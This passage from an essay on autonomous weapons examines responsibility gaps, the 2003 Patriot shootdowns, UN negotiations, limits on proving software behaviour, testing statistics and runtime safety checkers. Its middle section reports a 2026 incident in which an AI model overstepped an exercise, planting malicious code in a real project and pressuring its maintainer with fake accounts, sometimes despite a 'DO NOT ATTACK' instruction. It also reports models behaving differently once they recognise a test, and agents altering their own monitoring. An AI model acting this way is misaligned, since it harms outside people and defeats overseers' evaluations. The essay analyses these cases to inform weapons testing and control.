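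His argument is about machines that act for reasons of their own, so it is hard to apply to a camera drone that compares a score with a threshold. But the step about the commander depends mostly on whether the commander can foresee what the machine will do, and a drone without reasons of its own can still surprise the person who launched it.

Unpredictability also makes criminal prosecution difficult. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, which a drone cannot do. Prosecutors would probably have to charge the commander directly, and the statute's crime of causing excessive civilian harm requires the attacker to know that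 the harm will occur. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, a prosecution on either basis is likely to fail.

In reply, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", agreeing in advance to take the blame for whatever the machine does. This would make some generals more careful, but it works better for liability than for guilt. A volunteer can agree to pay compensation or resign, but agreeing to be guilty of a massacre doesn't make someone guilty of it. The proposal is more convincing when the signer knows the risk. If a general has read that a drone attacks surrendering troops about once in 500 missions, and sends it out 1,000 times, he has accepted an expected two such attacks.

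A second reply is that launching the weapon is itself wrong. A driver who sets off with a blacked-out windscreen can't excuse hitting a pedestrian by saying he couldn't see her. Similarly, a commander who knows that nobody can tell what a weapon will do in a crowded town knows enough to be blamed for using it there. It is even harder to claim surprise after a warning from the supplier, such as Anthropic's written warning to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

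This seems the better reply to me, but it doesn't close the gap completely. International criminal courts often require more than recklessness, so many of these cases would fall to national military law, under charges such as dereliction of duty. And if the reviewers did their work, the tests were realistic and the commander stayed within the limits, a wrongful death may be nobody's fault, just as a well-made shell can have a flaw that no inspector could find. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accepted this in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), and argued that the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. The state can still owe the family compensation.

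At the UN talks in September 2026, Turkey's delegate raised the same gap, saying that the law on individual criminal responsibility was not fully settled when a system picks and attacks targets without human intervention. The chair replied that this was exactly why the draft included terms such as traceability, predictability and reliability. These remarks come from an automatic transcript, not an official record (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

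### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days, killing three airmen. The Patriot uses radar to track aircraft and missiles, and its software classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. It can fire automatically or wait for a person to approve each launch. Like the Phalanx, it followed fixed criteria and had no learned goals.

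On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The criteria for such missiles were very broad because they had to cover many types used around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery lacked some of the codes for checking identity and was still waiting for communications equipment. The battery's crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

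The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Investigators concluded that the system had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre traces the false track to interference between Patriot radars placed close together. The crews were keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a commander ordered the launchers to "ready", the system, which was in automatic mode, fired.

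A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it. The system was built for heavy missile attacks, but the 2003 Iraq war had few missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights, so even a very rare mistake had many chances to happen. Patriots fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly a fifth of their targets were friendly.

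Each cause made the crews' predictions wrong in a different way. Nobody had expected a returning bomber to meet the missile criteria, or several radars together to produce a false missile detection. The precaution adopted after the first shooting did not prevent the second. A person approved the launch against the Tornado, but this gave little protection because the approver's only information came from the software that had made the mistake.

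### The same mistake until the ammunition runs out

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes control over an autonomous system as the operator's ability to predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and to correct it if the prediction is wrong. An operator who is less able to correct the system needs to predict it better, and vice versa. Nobody can correct an unsupervised weapon during its mission, so its user depends entirely on prediction.

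The damage from a wrong prediction depends on how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long it takes someone to stop it. Suppose a flaw makes a drone with eight bombs mistake ambulances for army lorries, and it attacks once a minute. If an operator must approve every strike, the first ambulance may still be hit, but the operator can then see the stretchers and refuse the second strike. If the operator only supervises, and needs four and a half minutes after the first strike to understand the mistake and stop the drone, it will have hit five ambulances by then, and with no supervisor it can hit eight.

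A soldier who fires on an ambulance by mistake may do it again, but is likely to notice the red cross or hear someone shouting. Nothing in the drone's software would make it stop, because it records each ambulance as a successful strike on a lorry. Fifty drones with the same software could destroy 400 ambulances before they ran out of bombs. Scharre warns that a military has to consider the damage that all weapons of one type could do at once, since they probably share the same flaw. In his less harmful example, eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line, a crossing nobody had tested.

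He avoids calling complex systems simply unpredictable, because most of the time they may behave just as their users expect. But nobody can check every possible condition, so users are less sure where the safe conditions end.

An unintended attack could also start or widen a war. The governments in the Tornado case were allies and could share their records. But if a patrol drone shot down a rival's reconnaissance aircraft during a crisis, the rival would have to decide quickly whether to believe it was an accident. The rival could not inspect the drone's software, and a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. If the rival's own weapons fired back automatically, the two sides might exchange fire several times before either leader heard about the first exchange.

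Human crews also shoot down the wrong aircraft, and when an autonomous weapon does so, a plausible software fault could give both leaders an excuse to avoid escalating. But the excuse is believable only if the weapon normally does what its government intends, so governments have another reason to want predictable weapons.

### Surprise, and weapons that do exactly what everyone expects

Demanding that a weapon be predictable means demanding that its user can foresee what it will do, and such a weapon can still surprise the enemy, as commanders have always tried to do. Suppose a computer picks one hour in ten at random for a drone's patrol and gives the list only to the commander. The commander can forecast every patrol, for an average squared error of 0. The enemy's best forecast gives each hour a probability of 0.1, for an average squared error of 0.09. A weapon that also surprised its own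 commander would gain no further advantage over the enemy, and it might attack while friendly troops were on the road.

Simple, rigid behaviour is easier for a commander to foresee, but an enemy who watches it for long enough can learn it too. Scharre uses the term "behavioural hacking" for an enemy exploiting a weapon's predictable behaviour to trick it. Designers can reduce this risk by varying the weapon's routes and timing while keeping the limits on its behaviour fixed, as long as those limits are not easy to exploit.

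A second objection, which is true, is that predictability doesn't make a weapon lawful. A bomb that always lands on the market its crew aims at is predictable, and so is a drone that attacks every vehicle on a road, civilian or not. The argument from the legal duties is consistent with this. A commander who can foresee what a weapon will do can find out that an attack would be unlawful, and has less excuse for ordering it anyway.

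For the same reason, the ICRC does not think a predictability rule would be enough, and it also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, however well they work. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of attacking civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender.

### What states have agreed to, and what the Pentagon requires

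Since May 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Parts of that proposal reached the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiators' draft from December, prohibits using these weapons if their "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It says states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks to help people anticipate the effects. States should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission limits without a human, including by learning during the mission.

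The July 2026 draft went further and required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. In August the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, suggested removing "adequately" and applying the requirement to the weapon's effects as well as its operation. Delegates argued about this in the first week of September.

Pakistan defended the requirement most fully. Its delegate said that people can judge a weapon's anticipated effects only if its behaviour is predictable, and that the judgment is useful only if the weapon then consistently behaves as predicted. Investigators need traceability and explainability afterwards to establish who was accountable. Turkey answered that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems and wanted the word "adequately" restored. According to the United Nations transcript of a later session,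 Australia, Singapore and Britain also wanted a qualifier. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with such weapons, called the requirement "ordinary common sense".

The US opposed any "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" because no such rule exists in humanitarian law. It was willing to discuss the terms if the text tied them to distinction, proportionality and precautions, but the sentence it proposed kept only reliability. It also saw no need for a new ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, arguing that existing prohibitions cover them. Russia said it did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them, and it would not accept the words without definitions.

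Russia's complaint is partly reasonable, because engineers, lawyers and the ICRC use "predictable" so differently. The supporters of a qualifier also have a point, since nobody can guarantee everything a complex weapon will do. But without a threshold for "adequately", each state can decide what is adequate for its own weapons.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch presented it the following week and described a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, but did not mention predictability by name. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still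 considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The United Nations transcript of the last day shows that Turkey had joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

The treaty's members met again in November and agreed on the 21st to hold further talks and develop rules within two years. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, says that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules and that the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement doesn't settle whether the rules will be legally binding. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

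The current requirement for American forces is Directive 3000.09, whose stated purpose is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and again after software changes. Operators must have clear information about the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching it on and off. The directive does not set a maximum failure rate, so the officials who approve each weapon must judge what probability of failure is acceptable.

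## How far can a weapon's behaviour be predicted or limited?

An official judging whether a weapon fails rarely enough would ideally have a proof that it never does certain things. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no general method can supply such proofs for every program, and some writers have applied this result to autonomous weapons. Engineers can still prove a good deal about one particular weapon. If they can't prove that it will never do something, they have to test for that behaviour or make it physically impossible.

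### Can one program check all the others?

Rice's theorem, from the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, applies to any question about what a program does if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No single method can answer such a question correctly for every program. One example is "Does this program ever order an attack on a hospital?" The theorem doesn't cover questions about how a program is written, such as whether its code contains the word "hospital".

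The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to build a contrary program, which takes another program's code and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code. If the checker predicts that it would stop, the contrary program runs forever; otherwise, the contrary program stops. When the contrary program is given its own code, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

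The same problem applies to predicting whether weapon software will ever attack a hospital. For any program, one can write weapon software that runs the program first and attacks a hospital if and only if the program stops. A method that always correctly determined whether weapon software would attack a hospital could therefore also determine whether any program stops. An appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general version of this argument.

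In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) turned the result into a moral problem. They start from the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. In their early versions, either there is no right choice or it depends on a fact the person doesn't know. For example, a guard might shoot a villain who is trying to throw a switch, unaware that the switch has rusted solid.

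In their last version, an engineer who may be malicious delivers software to control the railway's switches and hands over all its source code. A robot guard must detain her if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and otherwise release her. The code determines which choice is right, but no program can work out the right choice in every such case.

This is true even if the engineer truthfully promises that her software always finishes quickly. She could write it to run some unknown program for as many steps as there are digits in the input, and to misdirect the train only if that program stops within that many steps. Each run is short, but the robot would have to know whether the unknown program ever stops to know whether any input leads to a disaster.

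In a military version, drones land on self-driving convoys to check whether terrorists have altered the software, and must destroy only those with malicious code. Englert and colleagues conclude that any such weapon will fail in some cases. They also worry that a government could use the theorem to excuse a war crime as a mathematically unavoidable exception.

### What engineers can prove about one weapon

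That would be a poor excuse, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program, and a government can choose which programs to deploy. For example, anyone can check that a drone whose code contains no command to release a bomb will never issue one. Englert and colleagues accept that the cases where checking is impossible may be rare and artificial. They would prefer that nobody built these weapons, but they recommend requiring manufacturers to supply an exact specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification.

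Their argument also depends on inputs of unlimited length, whereas a drone on a forty-minute flight receives a limited amount of data and has a limited memory. In principle, someone could check every case, but even 1,000 bytes of memory can be in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. So for a real weapon the obstacle is the number of cases, and engineers can often avoid having to check them all by designing software that is easy to reason about.

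Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy some standard. They recommend building systems from operations already proved to be aligned, which guarantees that the systems are aligned too. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the claim of undecidability, arguing that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being moral. Fox's argument leaves the question open but provides no way to answer it, so the advice from Melo and colleagues is more useful to someone buying a weapon.

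It is harder to prove how learned software will behave. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) described formal proofs about machine learning as impossible at the time. A year later, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a method, Reluplex, and used it to prove properties of small neural networks that help drones avoid collisions. The method could prove, for instance, that a network always gives certain advice when another aircraft is within a certain range of distances and angles.

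Those networks received only a few numbers, such as distance and speed. A camera network receives millions, and some of the rules it should follow can't be stated precisely. An engineer can write "never release a bomb after the fortieth minute" as an exact rule and then try to prove that it always holds. This isn't possible for "never attack an ambulance", because nobody can define "ambulance" exactly in terms of pixels.

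### 300,000 clean flights

Testing doesn't require such a definition, because a person can check what the weapon hit. But a test record with no failures is weaker evidence than most people expect.

Suppose a weapon breaks one of its limits on a share p of its flights. The chance that n flights in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If testers see no failures, they can reject any p that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest rate they can't reject is about

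p = 3/n

A weapon that has completed 300 test flights without a failure could still fail on 1 per cent of future flights. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000 flights, testers need about 300,000 flights without a failure. That standard is reasonable, because a force that flew 1,000 missions a day would still have a failure about every hundred days. At forty minutes each, the test flights would take 200,000 hours, or twelve weeks of flying day and night for a hundred drones. A single failure during testing would raise the number of flights needed to about 474,000.

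UNIDIR pointed to Google's self-driving cars, which had driven more than two million kilometres on real roads by 2016 and still needed considerably more testing. It found comparable real-world testing hard to imagine for weapons that choose targets. A simulator can run 300,000 flights cheaply, but the results apply only to the simulated conditions.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that the weapon will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in testing, but neither assumption holds in war.

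Suppose that 3,000 of the 300,000 test flights, or 1 per cent, took place in smoke, and that none of them failed. Those flights show only that the weapon fails less than once in 1,000 flights in smoke. If half the flights in a real battle are in smoke, the overall failure rate could be 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times the rate the testers thought they had ruled out. If they never tested in smoke, their results set no limit on the failure rate in smoke.

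This problem is much worse when an enemy looks for the failures. For example, a painted pattern might make the recognition software classify an object as a lorry, but turn up by chance on only one flight in a million. The chance of never encountering it in 300,000 test flights would be 74 per cent. An enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on a hundred empty sheds to waste the drone's bombs, or put it beside a clinic to provoke an atrocity.

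A high confidence score gives little protection against deception. In the chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when the enemy has only set out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The score was accurate for pictures like those used in training, but the enemy has deliberately created a different kind of picture.

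Engineers should restart the count of clean flights whenever the software changes, unless they can show that the change doesn't affect the behaviour they tested. A unit that retrains its drones' recognition network every month would need 300,000 clean flights every month. A weapon that learns in the field could change slightly between flights, so nobody would have tested the version in use.

Tests of a single weapon also don't show how several will interact. UNIDIR points to "flash crashes" in financial markets, where trading programs triggered one another faster than people could react. Fifty drones flying over the same road on the same afternoon provide much less evidence than fifty separate trials, because identical software tends to make the same mistakes.

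### When the thing under test notices the test

A weapon built around a language agent would pose another problem for testers, because the agent may recognise a test and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, encountered this problem in 2026 while investigating an accident of its own.

In July, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model tried to insert malicious code into a real, unrelated software project and made fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. According to AISI (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, that the usual safeguards against hacking were off, and that the model exceeded the exercise's scope in 9 of 43 runs.

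At first, AISI could not tell how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. If a false belief fully explained the attack, telling the model the truth should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident.

A model working on a long task periodically summarises its record and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the exercise's scope.

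With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it went on to attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent. The ban might have worked better in the user's message, where it would normally appear.

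How a weapon's agent answers questions about the law may therefore be a poor guide to what it does in the middle of a long task. Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they had answered that an attack would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

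The errors in Mythos 5's reasoning all favoured carrying on. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid argument for the opposite conclusion. They suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about training to confirm this.

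They then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was an isolated case.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (per cent of runs) | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Harmful or out of scope |
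| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because something was in its way, so it might attack an easier target. Opus 5.5 reasoned that the attack would be wrong, but the newer Claude models also raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have behaved differently on a real network.

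More trials would not solve this problem. Suppose a weapon's agent always respects its limits when it recognises a test, but breaks them on 1 per cent of other flights. If it recognised every test, testers could record 300,000 flights without a failure and conclude that it fails less than once in 100,000 flights, yet it would break its limits on 1 in 100 combat flights. There is no evidence that this has happened with a weapon, and all of AISI's scenarios were hacking exercises. A camera drone's recognition network has no concept of a test that could affect its behaviour.

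### The same crisis in different words

Testers of a language agent also have to decide how to word each order, and small changes in wording can greatly change the agent's response. Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth examined this in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024). They asked five models to recommend, in their own words, a response to a fictional military crisis, and scored how much the answers differed in meaning.

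All five models gave inconsistent advice, and some pairs of answers to the same crisis had almost nothing in common. The researchers then switched off the models' deliberate randomness and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than the randomness had.

Those models are now old, but newer ones can still behave very differently when one feature of a crisis changes. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London made three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games, but escalated much further when the game had a deadline. A human leader might respond to a deadline too, but someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly underestimated how far it could escalate.

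Both studies used models as advisers or imaginary leaders and gave them no weapon to control. They are relevant to weapons mainly because they bear on how much testing is needed. If an order contains ten phrases and an officer might word each in three ways, the order has 59,049 versions. A military could reduce that number by allowing only a fixed list of commands, but it would lose much of the benefit of a machine that understands ordinary language.

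### Clocks, boundaries and bomb counts

A commander who can't confidently predict a weapon's choices can still limit what it is able to do. The firmest limits are physical. However badly its software fails, a drone carrying eight bombs can't drop more than eight, and one with forty minutes of fuel can't fly for longer than that. These limits don't make mistakes less likely, but they cap the number of mistakes, and establishing that cap doesn't require 300,000 flights.

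A software limit on a weapon depends on the accuracy of the weapon's measurements. Engineers might prove that a drone never releases a bomb when its estimated position is outside a certain box. If the estimate can be wrong by up to 30 metres and a bomb can drift by up to 50, they would have to draw the box 80 metres inside the real boundary. The proof would then cover where the bombs land, provided both figures are right. False satellite signals could make the position error much larger than 30 metres.

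A limit on the type of target guarantees less than a limit on time or area, because it depends on the software labelling objects correctly. None of these limits ensures that the drone chooses the right target within them. If the software labels a bus full of civilians as a truck, the drone could bomb it on the permitted road and within the permitted time, even though the clock, the boundary and the list of target types all worked as designed. A commander who shortened the permitted stretch of road from two kilometres to 200 metres would expose fewer buses to the drone, but would not protect those still on that stretch.

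### A simple program that can overrule a complicated one

Limits in software are useless if the program they restrict can change them, as some of the agents in the 2026 incidents changed their monitoring. Engineers therefore put the limits in a separate program. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version of this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complicated program proposes each action, and a simple program checks it against a few conditions. If the action fails the check, the simple program substitutes a safe action, such as holding fire and flying home.

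If every signal to the bomb release has to pass through a short checking program that the weapon's more complicated program can't alter, engineers can limit the weapon's behaviour without understanding the language agent or neural network inside it. Once they prove that the checker is correct, no release will violate its conditions, whatever the complicated program does. A designer can get around Rice's theorem this way because the proof only has to cover the checker.

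Even an imperfect checker can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the complicated program proposes a forbidden release on one flight in 1,000, and the checker misses one forbidden release in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, a forbidden release happens about once in a million flights. Testers would need about three million flights without a forbidden release to show this by testing the programs together, but only about 3,000 error-free trials of each program if they tested them separately.

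The combined rate assumes that the two programs' errors are independent. If both use the same camera and smoke distorts the image, the checker will tend to miss the same mistakes the other program makes, and the combined rate could be as bad as one in 1,000. A separate sensor helps, unless the enemy can fool both. The checker also can't enforce a condition that nobody can state exactly, so it can enforce a boundary or a limit on the number of bombs much better than a ban on attacking civilians. For that ban, Arkin's "ethical governor" had to rely on the recognition software.

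Adding a checker can cause accidents. UNIDIR warns that backup systems make a machine more complicated and encourage people to take risks because they trust the backup. A drone's planner might keep proposing a route that the checker rejects, until the drone runs out of fuel over a town. The safe action can also be hard to define. Holding fire is usually safe for a drone over a road, but not for a ship's gun when a missile is approaching the ship.

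### When the link goes quiet

A recall order can't reach a weapon whose radio link the enemy has jammed, so designers can make the weapon stop attacking when it loses contact. For example, the operator's station sends a drone an authenticated signal every few seconds, and if the drone misses several in a row, it stops attacking and flies home. If it stops attacking after thirty seconds without a signal and can attack only once a minute, it can make at most one more strike after the link fails.

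This ensures that the drone doesn't attack for long without a working link, but the operator may not be paying attention, and a bomb that is already falling can't be called back. Relying on the link also gives the enemy an easy way to stop the weapon.

Suppose the signal comes every five seconds and six misses in a row trigger the shutdown. If ordinary interference blocks 10 per cent of signals at random, about one in 2,300 forty-minute flights will end early by accident. If jamming blocks half of the signals, more than 95 per cent of flights will end early. The commander could allow more misses, but the drone would then attack for longer after a real loss of contact.

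Commanders have other reasons to dislike this limit. As UNIDIR points out, they may want radio silence to surprise the enemy, even though nobody can then monitor the weapon or switch it off. A submarine drone may be out of contact for most of its mission. Such weapons could not operate if they shut down whenever they lost contact, so people have to give them all their instructions beforehand.

### Instructions written in advance

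Devitt's chapter proposes a formal way to do this, which she calls an "advance control directive". The idea comes from medicine, where patients can record in advance which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. Similarly, a commander would sign a document governing what a weapon may do while nobody can intervene.

The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the legal rules, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, safety procedures, how to recover a damaged machine, and what the weapon must log for investigators. Devitt leaves the details to each country.

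The preparation matters as much as the document. Commanders would rehearse missions in a simulator with lawyers and technical experts. The simulation would slow down a fast weapon so that people could follow each decision, and speed up a slow one so that they didn't lose concentration. Devitt doesn't think a signature is enough by itself, because a commander who was given only some of the facts can't take full responsibility for what follows, just as a patient's consent may be invalid if the doctors gave misleading information.

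Such a directive would guarantee a record of who authorised what, and on what information. Investigators could then see whether the commander had considered refugees on the road, which would help them decide who was to blame. But the situation on the day may still differ from the ones in the simulator.

Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways nobody discussed. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine's functions, and that it will be unable to change its mind or depart from what people authorised. That is a reasonable expectation of a checker with a few fixed conditions, but it is too optimistic about a language agent, because Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when its own summary included "DO NOT ATTACK".

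No directive could list every situation either. If just twenty yes-or-no facts mattered, such as whether it was foggy or whether a bus was in the column, there would be more than a million combinations. The commander could cover the rest by ordering the weapon to hold fire in any situation the directive doesn't describe, but the weapon would have to detect when that was the case. If its software had labelled a bus full of refugees as an army truck, it couldn't distinguish the situation from the one the commander had approved.

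## Are human soldiers more predictable than machines?

One objection to requiring that weapons be predictable is that soldiers aren't predictable either. They panic, misread what they see and sometimes ignore orders, yet armies still send them into battle. On this view, a machine only has to do as well as a soldier.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that machines should be compared with soldiers as they are. He says critics imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions, and that decades of psychology show there is no such person. He expects machines eventually to comply with the law of war better than people ever have. Some evidence from Afghanistan supports him. The American research organisation CNA (2018) attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused there to misidentification.

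But a soldier who makes many mistakes isn't necessarily hard to predict, just as a missile that fails in the rain misses predictably. The claim needs evidence about how well anyone can predict what people will do under orders.

### Milgram's volunteers

The most famous evidence comes from civilians. In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of memory. Each volunteer had to give a man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteer could hear him scream. If volunteers hesitated, an experimenter told them to go on.

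In the standard version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 25 of 40 people continued to the highest shock. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) reports that this was 500 times the rate psychiatrists had estimated from the written plan, so they must have expected about one person in 800 to do it. Their forecast had an average squared error of about 0.62, where 0 is perfect. Giving every volunteer a 50 per cent chance would have done much better, scoring 0.25.

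Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam and colleagues pooled the 21 in which going to 450 volts meant obeying, and found that 43.6 per cent of 740 people did so. The rate was 37 out of 40 when somebody else pressed the switch and the volunteer only read out the questions, 9 out of 40 when the experimenter left the room, and 1 out of 40 when volunteers could choose the voltage themselves. A forecaster who knew only the overall rate would get a Brier score of 0.246, where 0 is perfect, and one who knew the rate for each version would get 0.189, so knowing the situation helps but leaves most of the uncertainty about any one person.

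*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a later analysis, by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy, of 136 recordings from the experiments. Each shock was supposed to be part of a five-step memory test, and nobody who went to 450 volts followed the steps throughout. They always pressed the switch, but they broke the procedure in 48.4 per cent of their turns, often by reading the next question while the man was screaming and couldn't have heard it. People who eventually refused broke it in 30.6 per cent of their turns before quitting. The "obedient" volunteers therefore carried out the harmful part of their orders but often neglected the memory test that was supposed to justify it, though it isn't clear from the tapes why.

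Milgram's participants may also have doubted that the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* reports that in 18 of the 23 versions, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who did not. In recorded interviews described by The Psychologist, most participants doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that Milgram constructed his bleak conclusion, partly by reporting his results selectively.

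Milgram's basic result on obedience is still hard to dismiss. A defence of Milgram in Scientific American counts 20 replications, some closer to the original than others. In Grzyb and Dolinski's *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), 36 of 40 people went to 150 volts, the highest level used.

Milgram's percentages don't apply directly to soldiers. A soldier knows the bullets are real, which should make refusal more likely, but has also had months of training in obedience and can go to prison for refusing. The psychiatrists' failure is more relevant, because they had to predict how people would behave in a situation they had only read about, and commanders often have to make similar predictions about situations they have never seen.

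### The men who supposedly didn't fire

S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian in the Second World War, made the well-known claim in 1947 that no more than a fifth of American infantrymen in combat ever fired their weapons, and generally as few as 15 per cent, according to American Heritage. He blamed an inborn resistance to killing. If he was right, most riflemen were quietly refusing to do what the army had trained them to do.

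Historians have good reasons to distrust Marshall's figure. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, reports that witnesses denied Marshall had ever collected such data systematically. Marshall said he had interviewed more than 600 companies, but by his own estimate of how long an interview took, that would have taken him until well after the war. According to History News Network, Roger Spiller, the historian who exposed the problem, blamed "intellectual sloth" for other historians' acceptance of the figure.

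Engen adds that even accurate figures wouldn't show a resistance to killing. A rifleman might hold his fire because he can't see a target, is terrified, doesn't want to give away his position or has orders to wait. Canadian troops fought the same enemy with similar equipment, and respondents to their army's battle questionnaires complained of too much firing but never of too little.

Marshall also seems to have asked each company about only one fight, so he could not have known whether the same men held back every time. If the same 20 men in a company of 100 always fire, a sergeant who has watched one battle can predict exactly who will fire in the next. If a random 20 fire each time, the sergeant's best forecast gives every man a 20 per cent chance of firing, with an average squared error of 0.16.

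### One company at My Lai

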